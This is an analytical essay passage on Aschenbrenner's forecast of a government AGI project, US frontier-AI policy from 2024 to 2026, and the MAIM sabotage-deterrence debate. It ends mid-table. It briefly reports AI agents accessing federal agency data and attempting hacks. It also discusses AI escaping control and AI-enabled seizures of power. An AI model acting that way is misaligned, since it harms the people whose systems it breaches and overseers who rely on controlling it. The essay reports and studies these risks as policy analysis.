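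Aschenbrenner says his main claim is descriptive, that The Project will happen whether anyone likes it or not. But in the same chapter he also argues that it is the only sane option, and that if it is coming anyway, it had better come early. The prediction and the recommendation need different evidence, since someone could expect a government takeover and dread it, or want one and think Washington incapable of it.

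Aschenbrenner recommends a government project as much for control as for security. He fears that the head of a private company with superintelligence could overthrow the government, and he prefers a chain of command that courts, laws and custom have restrained for two centuries. He also thinks regulation is too slow for an intelligence explosion, which he compares to fighting a war, with life-or-death decisions every week based on ambiguous data. He is not confident that a government project would be competent, but he thinks leaving the work to private companies amounts to hoping for the best.

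Aschenbrenner bases this prediction mainly on history. In early 2020 American officials played down the coronavirus, and within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had approved trillions in spending. His other example, the atomic bomb, fits his schedule less well. Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt in 1939, but the full-scale effort began only in December 1941. Aschenbrenner thinks AGI could become superintelligence in about a year, so a government that needed two years to act would be too late unless it became alarmed well before AGI. He concedes that the timing is an open question. This is a large concession, because even if officials were certain to intervene once a laboratory had superintelligence, they might not set up a project by 2028.

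### Whether a takeover is inevitable

Governments usually buy militarily vital technology. Armies depend on steel, electricity, jet engines and computers, and private firms make most of these for civilian customers as well. The secret part tends to come late in production, when a contractor turns ordinary inputs into a bomber or a submarine. Nuclear weapons are the main exception. If AI turns out to be a general input that is dangerous only when combined with secret data and military equipment, the Pentagon can protect the data and equipment and leave the rest of the industry alone.

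A defender of Aschenbrenner can answer that AI, unlike electricity, has a choke point. Training the model is the hardest and most expensive step, and anyone who steals the trained model gets most of the value of a cluster costing tens of billions of dollars. If the model can also do AI research, the thief gets the means to improve it. This is a good argument for guarding weights as closely as the state guards bomb-grade uranium, but a weaker one for merging the companies. His comparison with Boeing also brings him closer to his critics, since Boeing is a private firm with competitors. Only the merger and the single secure research team remain distinctive in his forecast.

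Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) disputes those parts. Its appendix responds to three reasons for thinking centralisation is inevitable. The first is that training will become too expensive for more than one developer. Forethought answers that if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two developers can split the revenue and both make a profit. The second is that the leader could use automated research to pull away from its rivals. Forethought replies that a government could require the leader to sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best, or to sell rivals the weights of models that took a tenth as much effective compute. The third is that national security will draw the government in. Forethought accepts this but notes that contracts and partnerships would also give officials a large role.

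The record so far favours the sceptics. According to *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, most of his technical and infrastructure forecasts were on track by late May 2026, but the laboratories had not merged, Congress had not appropriated trillions and no coalition of democracies had formed. His forecast of a government project runs until 2028, so it could still prove correct.

### The charge that the essay feeds the race

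Deogin (2024), in *Against Aschenbrenner*, rejects Aschenbrenner's claim to be merely describing the future and argues that he is "securitising" AI. Political scientists use this term when a speaker persuades an audience that something threatens its survival, which makes measures that ordinary politics would rule out seem acceptable. Deogin draws on Nathan Sears's study of how great powers handled possible threats to all humanity, including atomic weapons, biological weapons and the ozone hole. Sears found that they tended to fail when talk of national survival prevailed over talk of human survival. By Deogin's count, Aschenbrenner mentions "national security" 31 times and "humanity" six times. Deogin argues that once officials believe their country must have superintelligence first, they will race even if no serious competitor exists.

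There is some evidence that Aschenbrenner's essay was influential. *America's Superintelligence Project* says that people in Silicon Valley had discussed a Manhattan Project for years, and that the idea reached the mainstream with his essay. Five months later, a congressional commission on China made a similar programme its top recommendation. But the US was already restricting chip exports to China before the essay, so the rivalry did not start with him. Katzke and Futerman also judged in December 2024 that the idea had not yet much affected US military or industrial policy. At most, the evidence seems to suggest that the essay made a race more likely, not that it was the main cause.

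Aschenbrenner argues against seeking cooperation instead because agreements tend to break down when technology moves fast. When the United States and the Soviet Union cut their arsenals in the 1980s, each kept thousands of warheads, so neither could gain much by cheating. But if a few months' lead in AGI were decisive, a secret crash programme could overturn any treaty. He would rather the US negotiate after it had clearly won, offering China non-interference and a share of the benefits.

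### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman grant the assumptions behind the race but argue that they lead to the opposite conclusion. If superintelligence brings a decisive military advantage, and states are rational and know this, China would see an American project as a threat to its existence and might attack data centres or chip factories before the project finished. Katzke and Futerman see three ways for the US to avoid such an attack. China might not grasp what is at stake, but then the US would have no race to win. The project might stay secret, but the power supply and construction it needs make that unlikely. Or China might hold back because it thinks it has a good chance of winning.

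Aschenbrenner wants the US to have a healthy lead of perhaps two years, so that it can "cash in" some of it by slowing down for safety work. With a lead of two months, he says, there would be no margin for safety. But a lead long enough for that work would also give China a reason to attack, and he himself expects the incentives for a first strike to be "tremendous". His answer is to offer China a deal, but its leaders would have to trust the deal at a time when they could no longer enforce it.

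Katzke and Futerman add two dangers. An advance large enough to beat every rival would leave little time to work out how to control the system. The few people who controlled it would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies.

They conclude that the two states face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers restraint as long as it believes that the other will hold back too. Their illustrative payoffs to one state are:

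| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 10 | 0 |
| State races | 2 | 1 |

Let *p* be the probability that the rival holds back. Restraint is worth 10*p* and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so restraint is better whenever *p* is above 1/9, or about 11%. On these numbers, even quite poor inspections could be enough to make restraint the better choice.

The argument depends most on the 2, the value assigned to racing alone. If a government valued that outcome at 9, it would need to be at least 50% sure that its rival would hold back before doing so itself. Above 10, the game would become a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side races whatever it expects the other to do. So the argument can persuade only leaders who believe that winning the race would probably end badly for the winner too. Aschenbrenner thinks that controlling superintelligence is a solvable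 problem, so he would assign a much higher value to racing alone.

An agreement might also become harder to verify over time. Katzke and Futerman rely on the size of the data centres to reveal cheating, but they acknowledge that better algorithms or training spread across many sites could change this. A hundredfold gain in algorithmic efficiency would let a hidden cluster do work that previously needed one a hundred times as large.

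### One project or several

If the government does have a choice, centralising may not be the better option. Forethought compares a single Western project with several competing ones and finds that centralising could either help or hurt in most of the areas where it is supposed to help.

| Issue | For a single project | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| Racing between Western developers | No Western rival to outpace | Companies lose the incentive to compete on safety, and regulation might have curbed the racing anyway |
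| Racing with China | Pooled compute could lengthen the US lead | China might centralise too, and bureaucracy might slow the US |
| Security | Fewer systems to guard and more state resources | A single project might provoke earlier and more serious attacks |
| Concentration of power | Aschenbrenner's constitutional chain of command | No outside rival with the skill to expose abuses |

Forethought tentatively concludes that centralising would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. Competing companies have a commercial reason to sell their best systems to everyone else, whereas a single project would share them only as a matter of policy, which could change. A secret loyalty to a few people would also be easier to build into a system that no independent experts could examine. Forethought stresses its uncertainty, and puts the chance of catastrophe from misaligned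 AI below 10%. Someone who thinks the chance is much higher might prefer a single project, because each additional developer adds another chance of catastrophe.

The risk of someone using AGI to seize power depends largely on whether existing institutions would still restrain the people in charge. Aschenbrenner notes that the US military could already seize power, and that norms such as generals refusing illegal orders prevent it. But he also says a company chief planning a coup wouldn't need the staff's cooperation, because AI would have replaced most of them. The same would be true of a government project once AI did most of its work, so a president would need fewer people who could refuse orders. Katzke and Futerman therefore want the AI itself to follow constitutional principles that override its operators' instructions, and they doubt that anyone could develop these principles in a secret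 race.

Several governments could also build AGI together, an option that Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explores.

### What a centralised project could buy and would need

*How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) estimated how much compute such a project could gather. The Manhattan Project cost 0.4% of US GDP at its peak, and NASA spent about 0.8% at the height of the Apollo programme, equivalent to $244 billion a year today. Three years of spending at the Apollo rate would pay for a 100-day training run of about 1.2 × 10²⁹ arithmetic operations. Pooling the Nvidia chips that American companies were due to buy anyway, equivalent to about 27 million H100s, would allow 3 × 10²⁹. Berg and Ho's final estimate was 2 × 10²⁹ by the end of 2027, about 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4. That is an increase of four orders of magnitude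 from raw compute alone, compared with the two or three Aschenbrenner had expected. The chips would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average, and Berg and Ho thought planned gas plants could supply it.

Berg and Ho's date assumed an early start and three years of investment. A project that began in 2027 would have to rely mostly on chips that companies already owned. They estimate that pooling existing compute would bring forward the largest training runs by about a year. That is half the lead Aschenbrenner hopes for, and China could respond by pooling its own compute.

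Hastings-Woodhouse asks how to make a centralised project safer, without taking a position on whether to centralise. The Defense Production Act, which lets a president compel companies to accept defence contracts, might allow the government to take over so much compute that nobody else could train a leading model, though lawyers dispute how far the powers go. Under the proposal, Congress would give a board of technical experts legal authority to approve or block each new training run. Technical staff as well as leaders could trigger an emergency pause, and an internal audit team would check the work of the people managing the risks. Other staff would track rival countries' progress and develop ways to verify an international agreement, in case the project had to give up on building AGI quickly.

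Technical teams would report to the leadership at fixed intervals, whenever a model showed a listed dangerous ability, and whenever effective compute grew by a set factor. Existing company policies put that factor at between two and six. If automated research increased effective compute by five orders of magnitude in a year, teams reporting at every fourfold increase would have to report about every six weeks, and the board would have to decide each time whether to continue. Forethought worries that it would be politically hard for a project set up to beat China to stop, even with a comfortable lead.

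## What the US government did about frontier AI from 2024 to 2026

Aschenbrenner expected the US government to take charge of AGI development by 2027 or 2028. By the end of 2026, more than half the time he allowed had passed. From 2024 to 2026, officials bought frontier AI (the most capable models at the time), arranged to test it and punished one of the companies that make it. Whether these actions are steps towards a government project depends on which of four positions the government has taken towards the companies.

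| Position | What the government does | What the company can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Buys models and services | Turn down the contract |
| Regulator | Sets binding rules for all developers of a certain kind | Run its own research within the rules |
| Coercive partner | Uses threats or special powers to make a particular company serve the state | Stay in private hands, but refuse only at a high price |
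| Owner | Holds a controlling stake or runs the research | Carry out the government's decisions |

Aschenbrenner's joint venture falls between the last two. A government can skip positions, or take different ones towards different companies.

### Early calls for a project

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, published its annual report on 19 November 2024. MeriTalk reported that the first of the 32 recommendations was to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The commission's definition of AGI included systems that would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task", which is closer to what most authors call superintelligence.

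Despite the name, the commission wanted Congress to fund multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, not to have the government build AGI itself. It also wanted the Pentagon to give AI equipment a "DX" rating, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders before any others. The government would have become a very large customer with priority over others, which is some way towards a coercive partner but well short of an owner. When Axios (2025) interviewed two of the commissioners that February, both political parties were keen to outcompete China, but neither the White House nor Congress planned much regulation. Congress had not funded the programme by late 2026.

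*America's Superintelligence Project*, which Jeremie and Edouard Harris of the consultancy Gladstone AI published in April 2025, went further, covering not only security but also who would own, fund and command a national project. Because it came from a private firm, the report is better evidence of what people around the laboratories were discussing than of what officials intended.

### The Action Plan and the Genesis Mission

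The administration set out its policy in the AI Action Plan of July 2025, which declared that America was in a race for "global dominance" in AI. Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) found progress on most of the plan's 103 recommendations, although much of the work on infrastructure, energy and procurement was unfinished. Officials had accepted Aschenbrenner's premise of a race but concluded that private companies should run it. The plan also supports open-source AI, according to the summary in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*. A government that meant to move the best models to a secure site would have little reason to encourage companies to publish their weights. In mid-2025 the Pentagon became an ordinary customer of four competing laboratories when it agreed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

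The Genesis Mission sounds much more like a government AGI project. In his order of 24 November 2025, President Trump compared its urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project and told the Department of Energy to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data in one platform. Researchers could use the platform to train scientific models and have AI agents test hypotheses and automate experiments. The department had 60 days to list at least 20 problems, in fields such as fusion and biotechnology, and 270 days to show the platform working on one of them.

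The executive order creating the Genesis Mission provided no new money, but in December the Department of Energy announced investments of more than $320 million. Berg and Ho's Apollo-scale AGI project would cost over 700 times as much every year. The Genesis Mission uses AI to speed up science, while an AGI project would try to build the most capable general model before anyone else. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all joined the Genesis Mission as partners without merging or giving up control of their models. The government owns the supercomputers but is still a customer for frontier AI.

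Comparisons with the Manhattan Project are weak evidence because officials make them so freely. A letter from Trump, reprinted in Kratsios's *A New Golden Age* (2026), uses the atomic bomb and the Moon landings as examples of what American science in general can do. *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (The White House, 2026), written by White House economists, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Meta and Google as the organisations trying to build AGI or superintelligence.

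### The response to Mythos

Aschenbrenner thought alarm would get the government involved, as it had in the first weeks of the pandemic. A partial test came in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from general release because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

Officials drafted an order that asked companies for access to such models 90 days before release. Newsday reported that Trump called off the signing, planned for 21 May, because he did not want to risk America's lead over China. On 2 June he signed a weaker version, which asks for access only a month before release, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Companies take part voluntarily. If government testers find something dangerous, they can ask the company to delay the release, but officials have no authority to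 approve or block it, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

Aschenbrenner expected rivalry with China to lead the government to take a direct role in the laboratories, but Trump cited the same rivalry as a reason to keep the government's role small.

The White House finished its testing framework in August but had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). So outsiders could not check what the tests covered or what would count as failing. By then, OpenAI's models had begun hacking outside systems. Nextgov reported that the company's agents had accessed data from the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission and had tried to hack the Education Department's website.

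The response was another voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September. Trump called the one-page document "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as formalising self-regulation. The accord calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent board oversight, and refers vaguely to future laws. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility.

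None of this makes the government a regulator, since a company that ignored the accord would break no law. The White House had not asked for binding rules even after agents got into federal systems. Aschenbrenner could fairly reply that these incidents did far less damage than a pandemic, and that he was predicting what governments would do when they were much more frightened.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

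The government has been much harsher with one company, Anthropic, which wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused to accept any restrictions. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to compel the company under the Defense Production Act or label it a supply-chain risk, a designation meant for suppliers whose products could expose the military to sabotage or spying. He then applied the label, which shuts a company out of defence work.

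The government designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and the courts have ruled differently on each designation. In August a federal court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted the government's view that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models is a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

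The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is the clearest case of the government acting as a coercive partner. But the dispute was about how the military could use a finished model, and the Pentagon was not trying to direct Anthropic's research. The penalty also pushed a leading laboratory away from the military, whereas the joint venture Aschenbrenner described would require them to work more closely together.

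The court's reasoning could extend to every private developer, since all of them can influence the models they supply. If the Pentagon came to find that influence intolerable in any supplier, not only one it had quarrelled with, it would have a reason to want its own models. The case may also make companies feel less free to refuse to share new models for voluntary testing, because they will remember what happened to Anthropic.

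### The bills before Congress

Congress came closer to making the government a regulator, though only in a draft bill. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. According to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), it would require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year and suspend state laws on AI development for three years. The draft drew opposition from House Democrats within hours, and also from labour unions and consumer advocates.

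A tougher Senate draft emerged in September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft would let the government block the release of unsafe models and would impose a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. It too would override state laws. The power to block a release would make the government a full regulator, but Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found little consensus, with Trump still opposed to regulation.

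The November midterms gave Democrats control of both chambers of Congress from 3 January 2027. They plan bills on independent testing and on companies' liability for harm, according to Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026). Senator Chris Van Hollen, who is challenging Chuck Schumer to lead Senate Democrats, wants mandatory independent evaluations and a joint committee on AI (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader*). In a letter to both men, Hickenlooper (2026), a Democratic senator from Colorado, suggested that Congress consider banning "Recursive Self-Improvement", in which AI improves AI. Unless Congress exempted the government, such a ban would work against a government project like Aschenbrenner's, which would depend on that feedback loop.

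Passing any of this over Trump's objections would be hard. Hickenlooper expects Democrats to hold at most 56 Senate seats, and overriding a veto takes 67 votes if every senator votes, so at least 11 Republicans would have to join them. Democrats could instead attach rules to bills Congress must pass every year. They will also be able to subpoena executives, and Hendrix and Jackson (2026) are already keeping a list of promised investigations in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*. Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment bank Raymond James, told Reuters that a crisis could build enough support to overcome the president's opposition.

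### Proposals for public ownership

Public ownership of AI companies came up in June 2026, mostly as a way to share the profits from AI. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed putting half the shares of the large AI companies into a public wealth fund. OpenAI's Sam Altman told Sanders that he supported public equity but could not accept 50%, according to *Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman are all talking* (Cappelletti and Kim, 2026). Trump spoke of a "partnership" with the American public, and his administration had already secured a 10% stake in the chipmaker Intel. OpenAI was considering donating shares, while Anthropic stayed out, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026).

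The size of the stake matters because Sanders wants the public to have a say in decisions. In September OpenAI was reportedly raising money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, so half the company would be worth $700 billion and an Intel-sized stake $140 billion. The larger stake could make the government an owner in the sense used here, while the smaller one, especially without voting rights, would mainly bring in money.

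Adam Thierer argues against both "hard" nationalisation (outright ownership) and "soft" nationalisation (equity stakes or profit-sharing) in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He argues that both assume AI is too important to leave to competitive markets. Markets discover which ideas work because many firms try different ones. A government that owned part of the industry would have to choose which firms to support and which technical approaches to develop. Thierer thinks the history of state control over communications technology shows the harm to innovation and free speech. He would address the risks through broad taxes or generally applicable regulation.

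His argument is strong against a merged national laboratory, which would replace several research programmes with one, but weaker against a small non-voting stake, which would not require officials to choose anything. A better objection to such a stake may be the conflict of interest, since a government with $140 billion in OpenAI shares would lose money by delaying OpenAI's next model. Wilkins and Tucker (2026) argue in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* that critics of such deals overlook their civic benefits. The government's talks with companies were still preliminary in June, and Basu describes the September accord as being about audits and oversight.

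### How far the government has moved, and what would settle the forecast

By December 2026 the US government was a customer of several leading laboratories and had used coercion in its partnership with one of them. It had no binding national rules for frontier models and did not own or direct any of the research that might lead to AGI. Its role had changed somewhat since 2024, but little of that change was towards a merged project.

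Aschenbrenner's forecast is hard to test because its wording is vague. The contracts of 2025 already fulfil it on the loosest reading. A fair test should look for a single effort under government direction, the distinctive part of his forecast.

| By the end of 2028 | Would support the forecast | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Research teams | Leading laboratories merge, or their core staff move to a secure government site | Several companies still train rival frontier models |
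| Money | Congress funds AGI development at something like the Apollo rate | Federal money goes mainly to contracts and scientific projects |
| Compute | The government uses emergency powers to reserve chips for one effort | Companies decide how to use their own chips |
| Control | Officials decide which frontier models to train | Officials only test or license models that companies choose to build |

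A law that let officials block dangerous models would be a large change, but it would leave competing companies in charge of the research, with the government as their regulator. Some people would probably still see it as proof that Aschenbrenner was right. A programme's name won't be evidence that he was right either. On the day of the accord, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "AI" with "Super Intelligence" (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*), so a federal "Super Intelligence" project in 2028 could be an ordinary AI product, such as a chatbot for taxpayers.

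The next president takes office in January 2029, just after the period Aschenbrenner allowed for his forecast. Unless Congress can override vetoes, the forecast therefore depends largely on the current president, who has so far preferred voluntary agreements, and on whether an event before then frightens him much more than Mythos did.

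## Deterrence by sabotage: the proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Katzke and Futerman warned that an American race to superintelligence could provoke China into attacking the project before it finished. Three months later, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* that this same danger could deter states from racing. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran Scale AI, which supplies data for training models. The three expect rivals to sabotage any state's bid for superintelligence, and expect states that foresee this to hold back. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War stand-off in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return.

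### Why a state would attack a rival's project

Suppose the United States is close to superintelligence and China is not. If the Americans keep control of the system, they may soon have missile defences, drones and cyberweapons that China can't match, and perhaps a way to disable its nuclear forces. If they lose control of it, the system may endanger everyone, including China. Chinese leaders therefore have a reason to stop the project whichever outcome they expect. American promises would do little to reassure them, since nobody could enforce those promises once the United States had superintelligence. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, adds that even America's allies would have reason to worry, because a loss of control would threaten them too.

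"Superintelligence Strategy" aims above all to deter an "intelligence recursion", its term for fully automated AI research. A country a few months behind has fairly little to fear before that point, but once AI research is fully automated, the resulting feedback loop could turn those few months into a very large difference in capability.

The political scientist James Fearon doubts that even a large difference would matter so much. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that AGI won't give any state a reliable way to disarm a well-prepared nuclear power. Nobody could test such an attack beforehand, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random and keep its command systems off any network. If he is right, a country that loses the race still can't be safely invaded. But Karl Mueller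 of the research institute RAND points out in the same volume that leaders act on what they believe, so a mistaken fear of a disarming strike could cause an attack on a data centre just as easily as a correct one.

### The ladder, and the steps meant to steady it

Hendrycks and his co-authors arrange the possible attacks as an escalation ladder, with physical strikes as a late resort.

| Rung | What the attacker might do |
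|---|---|
| Espionage | Find out what a rival's laboratories are building, and where |
| Covert sabotage | Use insiders or hackers to corrupt training data, model weights or training runs |
| Overt cyberattack | Disable a data centre's cooling or power supply |
| Physical attack | Strike the data centres themselves |
| Broader hostilities | Threaten assets that have nothing to do with AI |

An escalation ladder gives the other side a chance to back down, but it could also lead to accidental war, so the proposal includes several steps to make the threat more predictable. Governments would tell each other which AI projects they would not tolerate and how they might respond. They would prepare cyberattacks in advance as an option short of missiles. They would build data centres far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people, and would avoid burying or fortifying them in ways that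 a rival might take for preparation to race. Inspections, perhaps partly done by AI, would help to distinguish an intelligence recursion from a data centre running chatbots.

MAIM is one of three parts of the strategy. The second, nonproliferation, means keeping advanced chips, model weights and dangerous capabilities away from terrorists and other rogue actors. The third, competitiveness, covers a country's economic and military strength in AI, including a supply of chips that would survive a war over Taiwan.

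Nonproliferation conflicts somewhat with MAIM because it calls for tight security at AI companies, while MAIM depends on rival governments being able to see into those companies and disrupt their work. Security would have to stop a criminal gang but not the Chinese Ministry of State Security, and American officials would probably struggle to defend that standard before Congress.

### Whether the threat already exists

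Hendrycks and his co-authors describe MAIM as the default. They argue that states can already spy on and cripple one another's AI projects and have a strong motive to do so. They also recommend that governments preserve this situation and make it more orderly. In April 2025, Wildeford and Delaney complained in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that the paper doesn't clearly separate its forecast from its advice. A defender of the paper, commenting on their article, agreed that the paper could have been clearer and said its advice is to keep AI projects open to sabotage even once technology allows states to hide or protect them.

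One can accept either claim without the other. For example, a general might expect China to sabotage American data centres and therefore want to fortify them. A campaigner might think no such deterrent exists yet and want governments to create one.

Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, a review of the debate from December 2025, breaks the forecast into three steps and puts a probability on each, given the ones before:

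- China expects a superintelligent United States to leave it almost powerless (70%).
- China then carries out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months (60%).
- The United States backs down rather than risk a world war (60%).

Multiplying these gives about 25%, which Delaney treats as the chance that MAIM slows AI development by six months or more. But the second step already includes a six-month delay, so on these numbers the chance of such a delay is at least 42%. The 25% is the chance that the United States also gives way, which is closer to what deterrence means.

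The first step depends on Chinese views, and the evidence about them is unfavourable. Delaney notes that more of the influential people in China than in the United States seem to doubt that today's language models will scale to superintelligence. Michael Mazarr of RAND writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that most reports on Chinese officials and experts agree that they don't see a moment of profound strategic disadvantage approaching. They regard the competition as gradual, and think that using AI and spreading open models matter as much as having the best model. Mazarr was writing in early 2026, before METR estimated that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled. Such news could change minds in Beijing, and so could a serious cyberattack by an AI system.

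The American side does not look deterred either. When President Trump postponed the order on testing new models in May 2026, he said he was worried about losing the lead over China. American policy shows little sign that fear of Chinese sabotage has restrained AI development. In April 2025, David Abecassis asked why nobody could yet observe threats or sabotage aimed at stopping AI, apart from export controls on chips. He was writing in *Refining MAIM*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence. So the claim that MAIM is the default is best read as a prediction about what states will do once they become more frightened.

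### Seeing what a rival is doing

A state can sabotage a dangerous project in time only if it knows the project exists. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold sets out the difficulties in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). Chips and data centres are visible but better algorithms are not, which is partly why DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025. Progress might come in bursts too quick for intelligence agencies to follow, and the work is spread over many companies and sites. Spying is itself provocative, because a spy who can measure a rival's progress can probably steal the results.

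Overestimating or underestimating a rival's progress could be disastrous. In one of Arnold's examples, American analysts see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is racing ahead, when it is only preparing a national cloud service. In another, they miss a new model architecture and respond too late. Each side also knows that the other may strike on weak evidence, which gives both a reason to strike first.

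Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without their proposal, and that MAIM at least comes with plans for inspection. They are right that a government can't escape the problem by rejecting MAIM, but that doesn't show that MAIM improves matters. A company that expects sabotage has a new reason to conceal its work, and a government that has announced it will act on suspicion has made false alarms more dangerous. Abecassis also found the proposal circular, because states are supposed to win inspections by threatening sabotage but can't tell without inspections when a threat is warranted. He considers having states threaten things other than the suspect project, but regards this as unprecedented and close to blackmail.

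The critics still have the stronger argument on visibility. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says a regime of threatened sabotage may well emerge by default, but it too says the regime would be stable only if each side had enough visibility and enough ability to do damage.

### Red lines and reaction time

Abecassis argues that waiting until AI research is fully automated would be too late. If AI went from automated research to a decisive weapon within days or weeks, a rival would have to notice, decide and attack almost at once. The line between partial and full automation is also blurred, because AI takes over the work gradually. A country could edge across it without doing anything that plainly justified an attack, a tactic strategists call salami slicing. Drawing the line earlier, at particular capabilities, doesn't help much. A model built to be good at ordinary programming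 will probably be better at AI research too, and developers can't predict how good.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer the point about time by saying that most projections have recursion taking months to years to reach superintelligence. This is reasonable, but it relies on a forecast of takeoff speed that nobody can yet check. Davidson and Houlden's central estimates would still leave a rival some months to act.

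They reply that deterrence often works without a precise threshold. American generals have hinted that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on the country's infrastructure might bring a nuclear response. They have never said how destructive it would have to be, and no state has tested the threshold by taking down the power grid. Delaney makes a similar point about Russia, which doesn't know exactly which incursion would lead a NATO country to shoot down one of its aircraft but is still more careful than it would be if nobody ever fired.

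This reply is a good answer to the demand for an exact line. It is less convincing about AI, because both sides can see a blackout or an aircraft over Estonia, while research automation is more like a rising percentage. Even METR, with access to Anthropic's internal data, could give only a wide range for the research speedup there. A foreign intelligence service would need to make a more precise judgment from outside and then base a military attack on it.

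### The comparison with nuclear weapons

Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made nuclear deterrence work and look for each in MAIM. They find four missing: a clear red line, an attack that everyone can see coming, certainty about who is responsible, and a shared understanding of the rules. They consider the other three doubtful because a state might not be able to retaliate after a first strike, its sabotage might fail, and an AI system, unlike a warhead, might escape its owner's control.

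Hendrycks and Khoja say that most of this criticism doesn't apply to MAIM. Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM relies on the threat of sabotaging a project before it succeeds. A saboteur doesn't need a force that can survive a first strike, and the risk of sabotage may deter a developer even if it doesn't know who would be responsible. They compare MAIM with American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme, and aim only to delay a destabilising bid for some years, until states can move to an arrangement that is easier to verify.

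This defence of the logic mostly works, because several of the seven features are irrelevant to a threat of pre-emption. But without the nuclear comparison, supporters can no longer point to the decades without nuclear war as reassurance. Mazarr argues that the Cold War did not become open war because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM would make first strikes the normal way to keep order. The comparison with Iran is also problematic, because Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

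The reply about attribution conflicts with another part of the proposal, in which states are supposed to use small acts of sabotage to warn a rival that it is approaching a limit. If engineers find a ruined training run and can't tell whether China, Russia or a bug caused it, they haven't received a warning. Anonymous sabotage can slow a project, but an escalation ladder is useful for signalling only if the target knows, or at least strongly suspects, who was responsible.

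### Does sabotage cost more than stopping?

The RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr raised an objection that applies even if states can see everything and agree on every red line. A state loses its AI project whether it stops voluntarily or continues and is sabotaged. If the two outcomes are about equally bad, the threat gives the state no reason to stop, and it may as well continue and hope to avoid sabotage.

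An invented example, whose numbers come from none of these authors, makes it easier to see what this depends on. Let stopping be worth 0 and winning the race be worth 100. A state that races and loses its project to sabotage ends up 5 worse off than if it had stopped, because it has wasted some money and time. Sabotage works with probability *s*. Racing is then worth

100(1 − *s*) − 5*s* = 100 − 105*s*

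which is positive until *s* reaches 100/105, or about 95%. The saboteurs would have to be almost certain of success to deter anyone. In RAND's version the 5 is close to zero, and racing pays at any value of *s* below 100%.

A penalty of 95 for being caught racing, such as severe sanctions or attacks on military bases, would bring the total loss from a failed race to 100. Racing would then be worth 100 − 200*s*, and the threshold would fall to 50%. A reward for stopping has a similar effect. If a state that stops gets a deal worth 50, perhaps because its rival stops too and shares the benefits of safer AI, racing is better than stopping only while 100 − 105*s* is above 50, which means *s* must be below about 48%.

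| Consequences of racing and stopping | Racing pays if *s* is below |
|---|---|
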